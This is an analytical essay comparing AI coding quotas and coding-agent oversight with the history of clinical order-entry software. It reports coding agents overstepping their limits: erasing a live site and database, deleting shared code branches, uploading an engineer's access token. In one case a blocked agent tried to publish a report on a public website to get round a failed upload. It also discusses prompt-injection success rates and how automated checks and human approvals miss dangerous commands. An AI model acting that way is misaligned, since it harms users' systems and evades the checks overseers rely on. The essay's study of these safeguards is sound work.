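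A similar accident happened without a mandate. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer updating a website with Claude Code, told Fortune that the agent had erased the live site and its database after a setup mistake on his new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent make changes without the usual checks.

Amazon has a target for weekly AI use, but neither the reporting nor the company's statement shows that the engineer used Kiro in December because of pressure to do so.

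### The March 2026 outages

Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. In the worst, customers could not check out or see their account information for about six hours. The company discussed the outages at a meeting on March 10, and the newspaper obtained a briefing note written for it. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, sets the reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC beside the company's reply, which Amazon also published as a statement:

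| | Reporting from internal documents | Amazon's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | The note described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor | Only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools |
| AI-written code | The original note referred to AI-assisted changes, and someone removed the reference before the meeting | None of the incidents involved AI-written code |
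| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools |
| Purpose of the meeting | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |

In the one incident that Amazon linked to AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI and blamed its own systems for letting one user's error spread too far. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

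Some of these statements can be true together. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Amazon's count also covers a few outages from about a week, whereas the note described a trend over several months, so one incident in that week is compatible with several since the previous summer. The removal of the reference to AI is hard to interpret because someone may have found it either embarrassing or wrong.

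The claims about approval conflict more directly. The Financial Times attributed the sign-off rule to Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who ran the meeting, but Amazon called reports of such a rule false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before releasing them. As reported, the reset applied to particular systems rather than to people using AI, so it doesn't settle whether the sign-off rule existed.

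To find out whether AI made outages more likely, Amazon would have to compare the outage rate of AI-assisted changes with that of other changes. Suppose 70% of outages involve AI. If AI also assists with 70% of changes, those changes are no riskier than the rest. If it assists with only 30%, they are more than five times as likely to cause an outage:

(0.7 / 0.3) / (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 5.4.

Amazon told The Register, a technology news site, that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools. The company gave no data that outsiders could check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Its statement would be much more persuasive if it published incident rates with and without AI tools, which it has or could collect.

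By October 2026, Amazon had revised its guideline for software engineers to emphasize results over which tools they use (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

### The November 2026 outages

People could easily blame AI-written code, without evidence, for a series of outages in November 2026. Microsoft's Exchange Online email service was down for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. The next day, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that United Airlines and the National Security Agency also had disruptions within the week.

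Microsoft traced its outage to two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months. The aviation agency's failure began with a router in Arkansas. In Deutscher's account, nobody attributed any of the outages to AI-written code.

AI may have contributed in a different way. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said authorities believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching security holes on a much larger scale than before. AI models have recently found thousands of these holes, and administrators with more patches to install have less time to test each one. That explanation fits poorly with a faulty router, and it is an official's general impression, not the result of a published investigation. If it is right, a company could suffer such an outage even if none of its engineers used AI to write code.

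## What does the clinical record predict for AI coding quotas, and where does the comparison fail?

If AI coding quotas follow the pattern of clinical software, five things should happen. The table gives the clinical basis for each prediction and an observation that would refute it. Much of the evidence on coding quotas is already public, so a prediction that matches it is weaker support for the comparison than one made before the evidence existed.

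| Prediction | Clinical basis | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits arrive late | Surgical complications began to fall a year after hospitals adopted order entry | Nearly all the gain comes within the first few months |
| Quotas inflate usage figures | Nurses could raise their scanning rates with spare wristbands | Employees under a quota do no more pointless AI work than those without one |
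| Checking becomes a formality | In the largest counts, clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts | Reviewers catch as large a share of planted faults after output rises as before |
| Companies blame users for software failures or do not record them | Veterans Affairs blamed data entry mistakes for orders that its software had lost | Incident reviews regularly trace failures to the tool, its permissions or a deadline |
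| Results depend more on the rollout than on the product | Deaths rose at only one of three children's hospitals with the same vendor | Results differ more between AI tools than between companies using the same tool |

### Late benefits

The company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests reached the target only in the tenth month. That delay resembles the clinical pattern, but individual engineers' output rose sooner. He et al. estimate that AI had raised the average developer's output by 32% three months after adoption, 27% after six months and 41% after nine. A stricter method gave 22%, 16% and 21%, which shows no further increase after the third month, although the last two figures could be due to chance.

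Most of the average gain therefore came early. Later growth came from heavy users, and the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated predicted her output better than the number of months since she started. Waiting alone does not seem to help much. The potassium chloride screen likewise kept producing errors for years until the hospital revised it.

These figures nearly refute the prediction for output. But the benefit that came late in hospitals was fewer complications and injuries, and the software equivalent would be fewer outages and faults. The study did not count incidents, so the prediction remains untested for reliability.

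### Inflated usage figures

Employees of the Chinese medical-device company padded their query counts, and engineers elsewhere wasted tokens because of leaderboards. The best evidence against the prediction that quotas lead to gaming is the doubling-target study, in which researchers looked for gaming and found none. He et al. estimate that the number of lines changed rose by a factor of about 2.2, faster than the number of pull requests.

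The results are consistent with each other if a quota's effect depends on what it counts. Someone else normally has to approve a pull request, but not a query or a token. Hospital measures differ in a similar way. Staff can inflate a scanning rate by scanning spare wristbands, but hospitals do not seem to have raised their Leapfrog scores by switching on useless alerts.

The prediction is well supported for quotas on queries and tokens, but it failed in the doubling-target study, the only detailed study of a quota on merged work. It could still prove right for merged work as human review declines. By the end of the study, about a third of the pull requests had no human review, so engineers could inflate the count more easily than when the company set the target.

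### Checking as a formality

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Approving such a request resembles overriding an alert, because in both cases a person lets an action go ahead after the software has paused to ask. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Anthropic does not say whether the two figures cover the same kinds of users and requests, so the difference does not show that people became less careful.

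Nor does a rate of 97% show that people aren't paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A careful user rejects those 20, plus 10 harmless ones to be safe. A careless user rejects 30 at random, which on average will include only

20 × 0.03 = 0.6

of the dangerous ones. Both have approved 97% of the requests, but the careful user has stopped every dangerous action and the careless one almost none. The alerts that doctors override pose the same problem.

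Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. The rejected plans show that users read some of what the agent shows them. The low rejection rate for individual requests is weak evidence that users ignore them, since a plan gives people much more to disagree with than a command to run the tests.

People may also have good reasons to approve quickly. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, where a mistake does less damage. Some users watch the agent's work instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust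 in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer but interrupt it more often.

But 21% of those surveyed approved requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver something, and tested that the code worked without reading any of it. A quota that raises expected output could put more engineers in that position.

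A better way to measure attention is to plant a dangerous request and see who rejects it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

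Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automated check to replace the requests. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so engineers may do better on real projects. Still, they would have to be several times more attentive to catch most dangerous commands. The decline over a session also resembles alert fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

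Reviewing an agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This suggests that telling engineers about accidents will not be enough, though it doesn't mean that warnings make people careless.

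Users cannot judge some approval requests, however carefully they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. Leaving out a command's effects is a usability hazard, much like an order screen that shows a dose without its unit.

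The evidence strongly supports the prediction for permission requests, but it is less direct for code review, because a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code carefully. The studies show that people check less closely when there is a lot to check. They don't show that quotas make this worse, because none of them compared engineers under a quota with engineers who had none. Clinicians were also already overriding most of their alerts before the federal mandate.

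### Blame and missing records

After the December 2025 outage, Amazon blamed user error and misconfigured access rather than its Kiro agent. Many engineers would accept that kind of reasoning. In posts analyzed by Baltes and colleagues, developers widely endorsed the norm that whoever submits AI-written code is fully responsible for it. One quoted a company rule that it is "never acceptable to shift responsibility to AI".

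Holding engineers responsible for an agent's code gives them a reason to read it before a failure. The rule is less useful afterward if investigators only identify the engineer and don't ask why an agent could delete a live system. Clinical software vendors made a similar argument about doctors, whom they called "learned intermediaries".

Agents also do things that leave no trace in the finished code, such as reading a password file. A company needs a log to reconstruct these actions, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of agents' activity, which suggests that many lack a good one.

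Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior also contains evidence against the prediction. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributed these incidents to an overeager model rather than to careless users. But Anthropic makes the model and can repair it, so it has more reason than a customer does to look for faults in the model. The published examples also do not show how many incidents went unreported.

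This prediction is plausible but rests on a few cases. A fair test would compare the cause given in the first incident report with the cause independent engineers found later, across a sample of AI-related failures.

### Rollout or product

At the company with the doubling target, everyone had access to the same tools, but heavy users gained far more than light ones. Seniority made little difference among engineers. Managers gained the most, about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. He and colleagues also found no clear sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after three major model releases between September 2025 and February 2026.

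This suggests that how people use a tool matters a lot, but the study covered only one rollout, so it is limited evidence about rollouts in general. The result on new models is also imprecise, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The comparison would also miss any improvement that reached everyone at once.

Other evidence suggests the product matters too. In Liu and colleagues' study of AI-authored commits, some tools introduced problems about twice as often as others. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automated check, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable check. But the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 19% when the agent had full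 access, a setting that a company or its engineers can choose.

In hospitals, the brand of record system explained almost none of the variation in Leapfrog scores. No comparable figure exists for the AI tools in these studies, but the large differences between them make it doubtful that the choice of product matters as little for AI coding. Settling the question would require comparing several companies that use the same tools but introduce them differently.

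### How coding differs from clinical work

The table shows how six differences between coding and clinical work should affect each prediction. "Stronger" means the difference makes the prediction more likely to hold. The entries are judgments about the direction of each effect, and the size of each effect is unknown.

| Difference | Late benefits | Inflated usage | Checking as a formality | Blame and missing records | Rollout over product |
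|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can often test and undo changes | Weaker | Little change | Stronger | Weaker | Stronger |
| Engineers can alter their tools | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Some companies dropped quotas within months | Little change | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Little change |
| Agents act on their own | Weaker | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
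| Output can outgrow review | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Models change every few months | Weaker | Little change | Stronger | Stronger | Weaker |

Being able to test and undo changes should bring benefits sooner, because a team can find and remove a fault within hours. The history of the code also shows who changed what, which makes failures easier to trace. But an engineer who expects to undo a mistake has less reason to look for it beforehand. These benefits also depend on good tests, and some companies have far better ones than others. Only 38% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed relied on automated tests when they reviewed an agent's code.

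An engineer can often fix an annoying setting herself, while a doctor has to wait for the hospital or the vendor. But if the engineer fixes a fault only on her own computer, her colleagues will still run into it. She can also just as easily write a script that wastes tokens to meet a quota, or turn off the agent's permission requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with these requests turned off.

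The federal order-entry thresholds lasted for years, but Meta stopped using AI adoption in performance reviews within months of starting. Dropping a quota removes the main reason to inflate adoption numbers. It should also reduce the pressure to skip checks and make it easier to admit that an AI tool caused a problem. But then no one can observe whether benefits would have come later under the quota.

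Agents that act on their own can help someone with little practice, which should shorten the wait for benefits. They can also use tokens all night without supervision. When something goes wrong, the engineer may get the blame for a command she never chose. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on the permissions the company has given it.

The number of patients limits how many drug orders a hospital needs, even if software makes ordering effortless, but nothing comparable limits how much code an agent can write. If agents produce code faster than people can review it, finished code either waits for review or reaches customers with faults, and both delay the benefits. Reviewers' approval also becomes a weaker safeguard against code padded to meet a quota, and when unread code fails, nobody may understand it well enough to explain why. A company can avoid much of this by planning for enough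 reviewers, so how it introduces coding agents matters more than how a hospital introduces ordering software.

A better model can improve results immediately, even if engineers learn nothing new. This weakens the clinical record's predictions that benefits will come late and that the rollout will matter. But a better model may also make checking worse, because reviewers will find it harder to keep looking for faults if faults become rare. Engineers may also be unable to reproduce a failure if the company has replaced the model that caused it.

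The prediction about checking therefore survives the comparison best. The one about late benefits survives worst.

Code is easy to change, but faults in it can cause lasting harm. Some code runs hospitals, and a software fault caused the lost orders at Veterans Affairs. Restoring an earlier version of the menu would have stopped new orders from disappearing, but patients had already missed months of care. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 32% of developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving agents' actions without a close look more often than other developers did.

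### Planted defects and review targets

A company could test its code review much as Leapfrog tests hospitals' alerts. It would add known faults to a small sample of pull requests, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove any they miss before anyone merges the code. As in Leapfrog's test, the sample should also include harmless changes, so that a reviewer who objects to everything does not score well.

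The faults should resemble those that AI tools produce. Reviewers would quickly learn to spot obvious typing errors, but an agent is more likely to write plausible code that does the wrong thing.

The results would be too imprecise to judge individual engineers, each of whom might see only one or two of the planted faults. They could still reveal a sharp drop in the quality of a whole department's reviewing. If reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted faults, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. Tying pay to the results would also give reviewers a reason to warn each other about the faults.

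Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers shows that the method can expose poor checking, but not that repeated tests make people more careful. The test also involved permission requests rather than code review.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of human review alongside the output target, and suggest deciding in advance which pull requests can skip human review. They did not test either idea. A depth target that counts comments is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a reviewer can meet it by leaving a remark about a variable's name on every change. The clinical evidence is also discouraging, since requiring doctors to answer an alert did not measurably improve their orders.

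Planning for review time is more promising than counting comments. Suppose a team of six gets 30 pull requests a day, and a careful review takes half an hour. Each engineer then needs

30 × 0.5 / 6 = 2.5 hours

a day for reviewing. A target that doubles output raises this to five hours, even if the changes do not get larger. A manager who sets the target without freeing that time is in effect asking for less careful reviews.

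Some developers whose posts Baltes and colleagues analyzed refused to review changes of more than 500 lines. A size limit makes each change easier to understand, but it also encourages engineers to split their work into more pull requests, so it would work poorly with a quota on pull requests.

### Limits on agents' permissions

Some hospitals make certain dangerous drug orders impossible to enter. A company can similarly withhold the permissions an agent would need to cause serious damage. An agent without the password to the live database cannot delete it, no matter how tired the engineer is. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of developers said they restricted their agents' access.

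Letting each engineer write the rules may not work well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agents' actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having an AI model review it. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them, so they still had to make those decisions themselves.

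Anthropic promotes a middle course, an automated check that blocks some actions and lets the rest run. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic itself recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

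Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because these sessions had already been flagged, the rates greatly overstate the risk in an ordinary session. Users also chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

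Blocking an agent can have side effects, as the hard stop on warfarin and Septra did. An agent may look for another way to finish the job. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public website, and the automated check stopped it. Limits on what an agent can reach are therefore safer than a ban on one command. Engineers also need an emergency bypass, like the one at Seattle's children's hospital, and the company should count how often they use it.

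### Staged release and incident reports

Releasing a change to a few customers first limits the damage from a fault, but it can also hide a rare one. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders a day, and a new version loses one order in 10,000. If the shop gives the new version to 1% of customers, it will handle about 1,000 orders a day and lose

1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1

of them on average. The shop would have to wait about a month for a 95% chance of losing even one order, and someone would still have to notice. Released to everyone, the same version would lose ten orders a day. Staging works much better against a crash that affects every customer than against a fault like the Veterans Affairs queue.

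An output quota that doubles the number of changes makes it harder to observe each one for long enough. The clinical evidence for staged rollout was also mixed.

Companies could roll out the quota in stages, as well as the code. If a company introduced its AI quota to teams in random order, it could compare incidents on teams that had the quota and teams still waiting for it. That would separate the effect of the quota from the effect of the tool, which the doubling-target study could not do.

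If AI skill counts toward an engineer's rating, she may hesitate to report that her agent deleted something, so her manager should not be able to use an incident report against her. Engineers call a report that looks for causes without punishing anyone a "blameless postmortem". After an AI-related failure, it should record the model version, the agent's permissions and command log, who reviewed the change, and whether a deadline or quota affected the work.

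This is compatible with making engineers responsible for their code, since they would still have to explain the failure and help repair it. Reports can also lead to a safeguard, as when Anthropic used examples from its incident log to decide what the automated check should block. The company has not separated the log's effect on safety from the check's.

### Written instructions and layers of checks

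Teams can also give an agent written instructions, such as coding standards and rules about what it must never change, and store them with the code. The best evidence on these comes from Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, who studied open-source projects that had started using coding agents. The figures below are for projects where agents were the first AI coding tool:

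| Change after agents arrived | No written configuration | Written configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the code | Up 53% | Up 27% |
| Warnings from automated code analysis | Up 24% | Up 14% |
| Commits per month | Up 38% | Up 28% |

Complexity here measures how hard the code is to follow. The study does not establish that a few pages of instructions halved its growth. Of the projects with instructions or other configuration files, only 3.8% had added any before the month they adopted the agent. Some teams may have written instructions because their code was already getting worse. Teams that write instructions may also be more disciplined or use better models.

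The gap itself is uncertain. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the two increases in complexity were 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

(0.423 − 0.236) / √(0.118² + 0.077²) ≈ 1.3,

which is too small to rule out chance. A company could run a much better test by giving instructions to randomly chosen projects before their agents start work.

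Instruction files also need maintenance, but in a separate sample of company projects, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that teams never changed 74% of them after adding them. An outdated instruction can mislead an agent, as an outdated wiki misled an AI tool at Amazon. Hospitals had a similar problem with outdated advice on open records in the federal safety guide.

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, describe teams that combine written instructions with automated checks and human oversight. One engineer's team turns any important rule into an automated check that blocks code that breaks it. Human reviewers can then concentrate on questions a program cannot answer, such as whether the design will still make sense in two years. Another interviewee's team let AI-written changes pile up for months without enough review, and eventually had to discard and rebuild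 a substantial feature.

The study rests on five interviews, one of them with a co-author, and a survey of 50 people. It describes what teams do and did not test whether layered checks reduce failures. The arithmetic is attractive if the layers are independent. With three checks that each miss 20% of faults, only

0.2³ = 0.8%

of faults would get past all three. But if one AI model misunderstands a task and then writes the code, the tests and the review, it may repeat the misunderstanding each time, and the three checks are then little better than one.
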